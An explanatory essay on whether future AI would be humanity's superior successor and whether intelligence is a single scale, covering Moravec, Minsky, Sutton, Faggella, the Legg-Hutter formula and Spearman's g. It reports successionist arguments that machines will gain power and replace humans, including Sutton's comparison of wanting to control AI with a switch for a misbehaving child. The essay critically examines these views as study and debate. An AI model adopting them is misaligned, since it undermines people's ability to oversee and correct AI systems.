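# Would superintelligent AI be superior to humans in creativity and other capacities, and is intelligence a single scale?

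## What does it mean to call future AI our superior descendants?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and futurists expect AI systems to become humanity's descendants, exceeding people on almost every measure, including creativity, and taking over the leading place that humans now hold. A successor is an AI system or lineage of that kind, and successionism is the further view that humanity should accept or welcome the handover. Backers of the idea of AI descendants have included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards).

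Critics answer that intelligence is not a single scale for ranking beings, and that creativity, good values and worth do not automatically come with it. Whether that answer succeeds depends on what the backers have claimed, which varies among them.

### Intelligence and superintelligence

AI researchers often use a working definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. By this definition, a program that can only win at chess has a little intelligence, but much less than a person who can run a shop, calm a child and learn chess. The definition leaves out how a person or program thinks, whether they feel anything, and which goals they have.

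Sutton favours a similar definition. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he endorsed the description of intelligence by John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave AI its name, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The goal can be anything, such as getting nuts for a squirrel or winning the game for a chess program, but there must be one. Sutton concluded that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, lack such a goal because predicting the next word changes nothing in the world. Patel objected that a model which had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton allowed that such a system has, in a way, the goal of finding a proof, but he distinguished mathematics from learning how the physical world behaves. So the descendants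 he has in mind are machines that would learn from their own experience for as long as they run, rather than scaled-up chatbots.

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic answer to what would make a machine superior. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which other writers usually date to 1965, by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In quotations collected at organism.earth, he defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...", and conceded that machines were ahead in speed and accuracy at routine calculation while people were ahead in imagination. By his definition, a machine that calculated a million times faster than anyone alive but imagined less well would not be ultraintelligent.

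In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", explicitly including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he used the word "intelligence" itself for a range of cognitive capacities, such as creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-learning.

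If creativity is part of what "superintelligence" means, then a superintelligence is more creative than we are by definition. But we would still need evidence that a machine that far outdoes people at, say, mathematics and programming will also come to meet the rest of the definition, since the definition itself doesn't guarantee this.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the term more generally, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He dropped the list of fields and the comparison with the best human brains. Many later writers use the word in this sense. It is vaguer than Good's definition in one respect, since "virtually all" allows exceptions without specifying which ones would matter.

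Good's and Bostrom's definitions both compare machines with people activity by activity, without adding up a total. A machine could therefore satisfy either definition even if intelligence were not a single quantity, just as an athlete who won all ten events of a decathlon would be the best decathlete however the judges weighted the events.

### Heirs of our culture, but not of our genes

A superintelligence might not be our descendant. The idea of descent is separate, and Moravec had worked it out by the late 1970s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that computers then were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at seeing, hearing and common sense. He thought the hardware gap could close in ten years, a very early guess, and then asked what would follow.

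Moravec argued that even machines no cleverer than people would have an advantage over them. They would cost less to make and maintain, would never tire, and could live in deep oceans and in space, where keeping humans alive is extremely expensive. They could also work as engineers and programmers and improve the next generation of machines. Moravec also assumed that the societies able to expand fastest come to dominate. In a mixed society of humans and machines spreading through the solar system, the human part would increasingly be a "parasitic drag", and communities with more machines would outgrow those with fewer. However benevolent the machines, *Homo sapiens* would "simply be outclassed". The ratio of people to machines would approach zero, and "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe".

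Nearly all of this argument is about competition. The machines win because they are cheap, tireless and quick to multiply, and the argument would hold even if they had almost no wisdom. In the same article, Moravec said that modern man is perhaps not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet. He attributed human dominance to culture, the accumulation of learned behaviour across generations.

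He gave three reasons for not minding if machines leave us behind. First, the machine society could preserve everything people consider important, including the information in human minds and genes, and could even recreate living humans if an occasion arose. Second, each of us will die anyway because of our biology, so whatever immortality we can hope for lies in our children and our culture. Third, a culture that held back its own growth would sooner or later meet a virus or an asteroid it couldn't handle. For those who would still rather not be left behind, he described a surgical procedure in which a machine replaces the brain with a running simulation, about a hundred neurons at a time, until the patient's mind is in the computer.

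Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* gave the idea its best-known label. Minsky adopted the label, and his *Scientific American* article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) based its case for such descendants on the limits of the brain. He cited Thomas Landauer's review of memory experiments, which found that people could not take in and later recall more than about two bits per second for long. Learning at that rate for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would total about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held. Computer chips already ran millions of times faster than brain cells. To a mind built to think a million times faster than ours, half a minute would seem as long as a year does to us.

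Minsky expected people to close this gap by replacing their own organs one by one and finally the brain, so he saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them". He answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children." He left open what those children should know, how many there should be, and who should decide their attributes, and he thought no existing ethical system was adequate for answering these questions.

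### Sutton's four steps

Sutton's argument is more compact than either, and he put it to Patel as a proof that succession, to AI or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
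4. Over time the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

Lack of consensus matters to the argument because it rules out a collective decision to stop. The next two steps lead to superintelligence, and the last puts it in control of the world.

That last step is about who ends up in charge, and none of the four steps ranks AI above people in worth, wisdom or decency. They would lead to the same conclusion even if the most intelligent things were cruel, or indifferent to everything that people care about. Sutton appears to accept this, since he adds that succession could turn out well or badly. The link between intelligence and power is also looser than he suggests, at least if Moravec was right that culture, not individual brainpower, made humans dominant. Sutton himself observed, while making a different point, that most people have no say over who controls nuclear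 weapons or nation states.

Sutton also argues that we should welcome succession. Humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be the great success of that effort. He also asked Patel to take the point of view of the universe, in which dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. People can copy intelligence by having children, without understanding how it works, but the makers of a designed intelligence understand it and can therefore alter it. Sutton counts this among the four great stages of the universe and thinks we should be proud of our part in it. The abstract of a talk by Sutton, in *The future of AI*, makes the same point that AI can be seen as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and that, if so, we should embrace it. But even if AI is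 inevitable, concluding that we should embrace it requires a premise about value, and the four stages don't include one.

Sutton called it "our choice" whether to regard the machines as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified. Patel, who accepted all four steps, did not think kinship would settle much. He said that Nazis were human too, and that people would hesitate to hand power to the next generation if they learned it would be Nazi. He wanted AI to be given robust values but no detailed life plan, as good parents try to do for a child. Sutton doubted that there are universally shared values, though he wanted any change to be voluntary. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* extracts a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, in which Sutton went further. He likened wanting to control AI to wanting a button that switches off a misbehaving child. When Price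 asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA.

### Worthy successors, and who believes in them

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, includes moral value in his definition of a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes the definition, which requires the successor to surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value. The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three, so that a sufficiently capable, intelligent and durable machine would for that reason matter more than we do. Faggella also compares his machine with all of humanity together, whereas Good compared his with any one person and Bostrom, in 1997, with the best brains in each field.

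He does not expect humanity to have much control over the outcome. In the TechTarget podcast, he said that people would most likely "fade out" not long after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly any intellectual work that people do), and that they should aim for "a nice way of bowing out". His own podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". He was not the first to use the phrase "worthy successor". Moravec (1994) used it in a talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, as one of two ways to describe robots that reason like humans, depending on the person's point of view. The other was that humanity had transformed itself into something new.

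The fullest recent reporting on how many people hold this view is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI. One researcher from a major AI company said over drinks that he would be fine with humans not surviving, since AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Vox traces the view back through effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon started in 2022 to speed up AI development, and through a 2015 quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist". Vox concludes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential.

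That may be right about influence, but it is thin evidence that many people hold the view. Going to a symposium is not the same as agreeing with its organiser, and the guests disagreed among themselves. Some were transhumanists, who want to keep an upgraded humanity going. Faggella told one dissenting speaker that he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him, which does not suggest a mass movement. The essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives a plausible account of why the view spreads where it does. People who build a technology they think dangerous feel a strain, and a story in which they are on the right side of history relieves it. But the essay calls successionist ideologies a "less common" way to relieve that strain than, for example, the thought that it is better if the good guys get there first. This reporting includes no poll of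 AI researchers, so the safest description is a minority view with some well-placed adherents.

### Five propositions in one

"AI will be our superior descendant" packs together at least five claims:

1. AI systems will exceed humans on almost all measures of mental ability.
2. Intelligence is a single scale: of any two beings, one is more intelligent or they are equal.
3. Creativity rises with intelligence.
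4. Better values rise with intelligence.
5. The superior being has greater worth, and may replace the inferior one.

Each of these claims could be true while others are false, and their advocates don't hold them as a set. For example, Minsky guessed in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that exceptional gifts may be little more than better ways of learning. A child who rearranges building blocks in clever ways might also rearrange how it learns. If so, creativity should come with general learning ability, in machines as in people. Someone could believe that and still think AI will stall well short of human level, while someone else could expect AI to overtake people at nearly everything but not creativity.

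Moravec's 1994 talk separates ability from values. He predicted that robots would surpass humanity "in mind and body" within about fifty years, but he wanted humans to keep the vote, write laws into the robots' characters, and banish freely growing superintelligence to outer space because it was too dangerous for Earth. He expected the beings in space to be mostly decent, mainly because long-lived beings with good memories would do business with the trustworthy and shun cheats. This argument relies on incentives, which could lead even a clever being with bad values to behave well.

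The claim about worth combines two claims, that one being matters more than another and that it has a right to take the other's place. The first could be true without the second. The claim must also explain what worth depends on, and people sympathetic to AI successors differ from Faggella on this. *Should The Future Be Human?*, for instance, treats individuality as a condition. It expresses more willingness to accept AIs that are clearly many distinct individuals, and worry about an AI society closer to a hive mind. It also asks whether AIs would have art, philosophy and curiosity. A machine could lack any of these qualities even if it beat every human at every test.

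The single scale is the only one of these ideas that none of the advocates argues for. Minsky comes close to denying it. He wrote that human thought has many ingredients and accused philosophers who want to explain the mind by one basic ability of "physics envy". Yet Sutton speaks of "the most intelligent things around", and Faggella of an entity with more intelligence than all of humanity. Both assume that we could tell who has more intelligence, either because one scale measures everyone or because the AI will be ahead in every respect.

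## What would have to be true for intelligence to be a single scale?

Height is a single scale. Any two people are either equally tall or one is taller, and if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol. Mathematicians call this a total order. Ancestry is a partial order, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. A grandmother comes before her granddaughter, but neither of two cousins comes before the other.

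If intelligence is a single scale, like height, there must be a way to turn a being's performance on many different tasks into one position in a ranking. A small invented example shows why this is hard.

### Dominance and composite scores

Suppose that examiners mark two AI systems, S and D, and a person, P, out of 100 on four tasks.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Storytelling | Childcare | Composite, equal weights | Composite, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 |
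|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System S | 100 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 65 | 59 |
| Person P | 40 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 62.5 | 66 |
| System D | 100 | 95 | 80 | 95 | 92.5 | 91.5 |

The last two columns are composite scores, which the examiners calculate by choosing a weight for each task, multiplying each mark by its weight and adding the results. If all four tasks count equally, S beats P by 65 to 62.5. If mathematics and programming count for 0.2 each and the other two tasks for 0.3 each, P beats S by 66 to 59, although their marks on each task are the same as before. If the weight is split evenly within each pair of tasks, S leads whenever mathematics and programming together get more than about 47% of the total. So anyone who wants to know whether S or P is more intelligent must first decide whether those two subjects should get 45% or 50% of the weight, and it is hard to see what could settle that.

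Ranking System D above S and P requires no such decision. D dominates each of them, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Its composite score is therefore higher than theirs under any positive weights.

Testing for dominance also requires fewer assumptions, because examiners only have to judge who did better on each task. To calculate a composite score, they must also assume that ten marks in storytelling are worth as much as ten marks in mathematics. Marking childcare out of 200 instead of 100 would double its weight in that score.

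So one being can be more intelligent than another even if there is no scale of intelligence. But dominance is only a partial order, because it doesn't rank pairs like S and P, where each is better at something. A person and a pocket calculator are such a pair, so dominance doesn't yield a single scale. A single scale therefore needs either a correct set of weights, or abilities that rise and fall together so closely that the weights hardly matter.

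### What counts as "almost all" measures?

Good's ultraintelligent machine would be like D. The usual claim about AI descendants is only that they will exceed us on almost all measures, and Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence also allows exceptions. A machine could meet this weaker standard more easily, but checking whether it had would require counting the measures, and the count depends on how finely we divide them.

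If the examiners split mathematics into ten branches, and S scores 100 and P scores 40 on each, there are thirteen measures and S is ahead on eleven. If they instead leave mathematics whole and split childcare into ten skills, such as soothing a baby and spotting a fever, and S and P each score the same on every skill as they did on childcare as a whole, P is ahead on eleven of the thirteen. Which of them is ahead on almost all measures therefore depends on how the examiners split the tasks, even though both lists cover the same abilities. Giving every measure equal weight doesn't solve this, because whoever splits the tasks is then choosing the weights.

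Ranking beings by who wins more tasks can also produce a circle, which isn't even a partial order. Suppose A scores 3, 2 and 1 on three tasks, B scores 2, 1 and 3, and C scores 1, 3 and 2. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Requiring a larger majority doesn't prevent this, since ten beings and ten tasks can form a circle in which each being beats the next on nine tasks.

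Someone must also decide which tasks belong on the list. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that this can't be a purely technical decision, because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. They take their examples from definitions of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which treats other kinds of work as less valuable. The framework *Levels of AGI* excludes physical tasks, whereas Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. A system that could prove theorems but couldn't make coffee might do well under *Levels of AGI* but would fail Wozniak's test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that people with different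 values can legitimately choose different tasks, and want them to be open about those choices.

The phrase "almost all" still has meaning. If a machine did everything better than people except whistle, few people would object to calling it superior in ability. The dispute becomes serious when the exceptions are things many people care about.

### A formula for universal intelligence

The most serious attempt to fix the weights by mathematics, and not by taste, is that of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Both have since been senior researchers at Google DeepMind. They began with the familiar idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned it into a formula:

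Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent. It can be anything that chooses its next action in the light of what has happened so far, including a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but since the environment determines what earns a reward, the task can be almost anything.
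- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, a single number for the agent's intelligence.

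In one of Legg and Hutter's example environments, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads before they are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, a player who can learn will notice and switch to guessing none or two. The formula adds up an agent's success over infinitely many environments, from games as simple as this to ones of any complexity.

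The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is each environment's weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and every further bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because giving infinitely many environments the same positive weight would make the total infinite. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When asked how the series 2, 4, 6, 8 continues, we answer 10, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will on average do well under this weighting.

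Some of the resulting rankings are sensible. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher, since it could exploit at least the obvious regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every possible environment that fits its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

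Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program that does a given job. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, conceded that this makes it hard to build a practical test. But this difficulty in measuring intelligence leaves open whether there is a single quantity to measure, since a quantity can exist before anyone is able to measure it.

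Using Occam's razor to set the weights is a deeper problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the effort to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. Success in simple situations isn't necessarily worth more just because it may be wise to expect simple explanations when we don't know what situation we are in. If a program that described a hospital ward were even a hundred bits longer than one that described noughts and crosses, the formula would give the ward about a million trillion trillion times less weight. Legg and Hutter could answer that an agent that learns well in simple environments will tend to learn well in complicated ones too. That may be true, but their case for the weights would then depend on this link between the two abilities, which needs evidence.

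### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a programming language, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter thought this would make little difference, because any such machine can imitate any other by using a translation program. Changing machines therefore lengthens the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator. For example, a short program can produce a string of a trillion zeros in every reasonable language.

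A fixed number of extra bits adds little to the length of a million-bit program. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits divide the weight by about a thousand, and one environment may need those bits while another doesn't.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the weighting of environments can decide which agents rank highest. They described an environment with two buttons. Pressing the first leads to "heaven", the maximum reward for ever, and pressing the second leads to "hell", no reward for ever. They then constructed a weighting that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight and shares out the rest in the usual way. It still meets the formal requirements, since every environment keeps some weight. Under this weighting, any agent that starts with the first button scores above 0.999, and any agent that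 starts with the second scores below 0.001. Nothing else either agent can do makes much difference, and swapping the buttons reverses the ranking.

We can use the same construction against any particular agent by making its first move the fatal one. So AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible under one weighting, scores close to zero under another. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a weighting that puts it as close to the top as we like. They concluded that intelligence, as measured by the formula Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

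One objection is that no reasonable person would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Requiring short translations of programs to and from an agreed machine isn't enough either, because someone still has to choose that machine.

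The result proves only that the formula alone doesn't determine a ranking. Two machines that a programmer might actually choose may well rank a person and Deep Blue in the same order of intelligence. But anyone who relies on that agreement is no longer claiming that there is a universal scale, only that all sensible weightings give the same answer in some cases.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other over the full set of environments a computer can simulate. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes anything else. For example, an exam that gave marks only for answering that 7 times 8 is 54 would favour a child who made that mistake over an expert mathematician. Even system D would lose to some other agent in an environment like that. Dominance therefore only makes sense relative to a limited list of tasks,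 which people have to choose.

People sometimes argue against superintelligence by citing the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Roughly, the theorems imply that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods do equally well on average. For example, there are sixteen possible sequences of four digits in which each digit is 0 or 1. Two of them begin with 0, 0, 0. One continues with 0 and the other with 1, so a predictor who expects the pattern to continue is right as often as one who expects it to break.

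These theorems confirm that no agent can be better than all others unless we assume something about which problems matter. They don't rule out a machine that outdoes us at everything we care about, because almost all the problems they average over are patternless, unlike the world we live in. A machine that was better than us at every task we will ever face would have to be worse at others, but those could be problems nobody will ever face.

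### Is "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase?

The best-known popular attack on the single scale is *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension, and he infers from this that a takeover by superhuman AI is a kind of myth.

Kelly compares the usual picture of intelligence to loudness, with small animals at the quiet end, geniuses at the loud end, and a superintelligence louder still. He thinks this picture is as mistaken as the old ladder of nature, which placed fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals, and humans at the top. Every species alive today descends from about three billion years of unbroken reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. He then challenges the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an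 octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, but there is no accepted way to do it. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who believes in a total order, in which every pair can be ranked, but it doesn't rule out ranking some pairs. Kelly's list doesn't include an earthworm, for example. Most people would say without hesitation that a gorilla is more intelligent than an earthworm, and they wouldn't feel that they needed a scale to say so.

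Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a direct reply to Kelly, develops this point with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the job than the blogger, because they are ahead of him in all of those skills. Intelligence could likewise have many dimensions, and a machine could still be smarter than us by being ahead on all of them. On this view, machines would pass us in one dimension after another, as they have been doing for years, rather than overtaking us on a single day.

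A reader commented on the post that we know fairly well which skills make a good centre fielder and can measure them objectively, and asked whether the same is true of intelligence. This is a good objection, because showing dominance requires a complete list of the relevant abilities and we might have left some out. But a missing ability would make a claim of superiority uncertain, or perhaps false, rather than meaningless.

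Kelly's second defence is that nothing like D will exist. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, he says, so a general-purpose mind will do many things fairly well but none as well as a specialist. He adds that machines as a class can beat us at running, lifting and cutting, but no one machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. This prediction about technology would make no sense if "better at everything than a person" were meaningless. The trade-off is also less of an obstacle than he suggests. An ordinary car is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, but it beats a pedestrian at both speed and carrying. A machine wouldn't have to be the best possible machine at any task to outdo people at all of them.

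### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful case against what they call the linear model of intelligence, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale. The familiar story of AI progress relies on this model, with narrow AI at the bottom, human-level AI higher up, and superintelligence above that. Forecasts that intelligence will grow exponentially also rely on it, since plotting intelligence over time requires measuring it as a single quantity.

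Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument is about weights. Someone could divide all of cognition into types of task, assign each type a weight, and measure how well a system does at each. The model might even include a rule that incompetence at an important task lowers the total, however brilliant the system is elsewhere. If this Model X gives the system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different number. They conclude that any precise score is arbitrary.

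They also point out how much the usual list of tasks favors humans. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Judging our intelligence by how we perform underwater would be as unfair as putting a chatbot's server in the desert without a power supply and calling it stupid. IQ tests don't solve the problem, because a language model can score above the human average without having the other abilities that may go with a good score in people.

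Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like Legg and Hutter, think of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across environments. The two pairs disagree about whether there is a non-arbitrary way to weight the environments, and Leike and Hutter's theorem supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that there isn't.

But the argument from Model X and Model Y proves less about comparisons than about scores. D may get very different scores in two models and still rank ahead of P in both. A comparison can also hold when people only partly agree on the weights. Suppose everyone accepts that mathematics and programming in the example above should have equal weights totaling between 50% and 80%, with the rest split equally between the other two tasks, but nobody can settle the exact total. Then S is ahead of P on every acceptable weighting, even though S doesn't dominate P and neither has a correct score.

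Bostrom seems to have had something like this in mind. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote as an example of the linear model, he wrote in 2014 that the best AI system was then far below humans "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". That can be true without a single scale, as long as the reasonable metrics agree, and in 2014 they probably did. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar judgement when they allow that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric of narrowness. Their argument is strongest for a system with some very high and some very low abilities, because the reasonable metrics might not agree about it.

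Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have such a profile. They call an intelligence "familiar" if it thinks as we do and "strange" if it combines superhuman ability in some areas with surprising failures in others, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that a blunder no person would make doesn't prove that a system is far below us, as a linear model would suggest. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. So one absurd mistake or one brilliant result is weak evidence about a system's other abilities.

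They also predict that machines with a mix of strengths and weaknesses are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything, because AI systems have a different architecture from ours. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions, since an AI could exceed us in all of them.

### One capacity or many?

The dispute over weights rests on an older one about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) divides opinion into two camps. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal process, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that intelligence consists of many capacities, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that comparing the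 intelligence of different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless.

Pluralists and realists disagree about cases like the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This method would be disastrous in a forest, where an animal that steers by landmarks would do far better. Pluralists see two different abilities, each suited to its surroundings. Realists see two approximate solutions to the single problem of finding a good route under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that only an outside observer, with human purposes in mind, would call it one problem.

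Oldenburg and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's formula as an example of realism, because adding up rewards from different environments assumes that those rewards are comparable. But a realist need not believe in a single scale. Oldenburg and colleagues note that there could be one ideal way of turning computing resources into performance even if we couldn't rank every actual system against every other. Similarly, we can know that two archers missed the same target without knowing whether a shot that is too high is better than one that is too far left.

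Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem for pluralism. If intelligence is whatever enables a creature to succeed in its own surroundings, every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one from another. They suggest that pluralists should instead ask about more useful properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents or how efficient it is in its environment. Systems can be compared on these properties too, but only within a particular setting.

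The strict pluralist view also seems too strong for the question of whether AI will surpass people. A calculator and an accountant may do quite different things when they add up a column of figures, and it may be that only the accountant understands what the figures are for, but a client who wants the right total can still check which of them got it. When people choose a task and a standard of success, they can compare anything that attempts the task, whatever goes on inside it. These task-by-task comparisons don't give us a single scale, and realism wouldn't give us one either without an agreed way of measuring distance from the ideal.

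Many researchers take positions in between. A researcher could believe that intelligence has one underlying process and still test AI systems separately in each field, because no universal test is available yet.

### Size and physical fitness

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on 1 April, a few weeks before Kelly's essay, offered seven spoof proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. According to one, it is unclear whether "human-level largeness" means having the same height, volume or weight as a person, or perhaps some more complex trait such as the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Since there are infinitely many ways to measure largeness, the spoof reasoning goes, any machine will surely be larger than us on some measures and smaller on others.

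The parody works because its argument has the same form as the one about intelligence, yet its conclusion is false, since a cruise ship is larger than a person. Garfinkel and colleagues have therefore shown that "there are many measures" can't by itself rule out "greater than human". In a footnote, they concede a point that helps the other side, which is that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". A lamp post is taller than a person and may be thinner, so there is no useful answer to which is larger overall. The cruise ship is like D and the lamp post is like S, but the parody doesn't show which of them future AI will resemble.

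The blog post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the parody to argue that the objection is a quibble. Its author accepts that intelligence has many facets and that current AI is extremely uneven, but would say AI has reached general intelligence when we can no longer find any way in which it is less capable than we are. The exact date might be hard to identify, just as it is hard to name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. The author then asks whether adult humans are smarter than chimpanzees in literally every way, admits that they aren't, and falls back on the fact that humans can reshape the world. This replaces the test of matching us in every way with a test of power. A commenter on the post expects that AI systems, however skilled, will always do some things that look incredibly dumb to us and are bad for them.

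Physical fitness is a closer comparison than size. It has many components, and one person may be the better sprinter while another is the better high jumper. But people who are good at one of these tend to be good at the other, so we can call someone fit without first agreeing on how to weight the components. A person who trains every day will outdo one who never exercises on nearly every test, so any sensible weighting will put the first ahead. There is no clear answer to whether a champion sprinter is fitter than a champion weightlifter. A scale of this kind works well for large differences, but not for small ones or for differences between specialists.

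Something similar could be true of intelligence if mental abilities are correlated strongly enough. They might be, because a single good method of learning could improve many skills at once, and a designer with a limited budget will often do best to improve whatever a machine does worst. Whether mental abilities are correlated in people, animals and AI systems is an empirical question.

However, the evidence would have to come from the right population. Among people, strength and agility may go together because both benefit from exercise and good health. A forklift truck can lift more than any weightlifter, but it can't jump. We can't infer how these abilities are related in a forklift from how they are related in people, and the same could be true of mental abilities in machines and people.

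## Do the abilities of people and animals fall on one scale?

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. The first careful evidence came from the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904). He collected examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics from boys at a preparatory school, tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear, and obtained a ranking of their musical talent. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of these measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the boys ranked in the same order on both, and 0 that their rank on one gave no clue to their rank on the other.

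All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40, between music and hearing pitch, to 0.83, between classics and French. Surprisingly, a boy's rank in music predicted his rank in classics better than it predicted how well he heard pitch. The main results rest on only the 22 boys who took music lessons, but later researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes this as one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

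It is only a tendency, and it allows for many exceptions. Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top in his lessons.

### Extracting a general factor

Spearman proposed that each ability depends partly on a general factor, now called g, shared by all of them, and partly on a factor specific to that ability. If marks in Latin correlate with g at 0.8 and marks in drawing at 0.6, and the two subjects have nothing else in common, their marks will correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. We can work backwards from a table of correlations to estimate how much each test depends on g.

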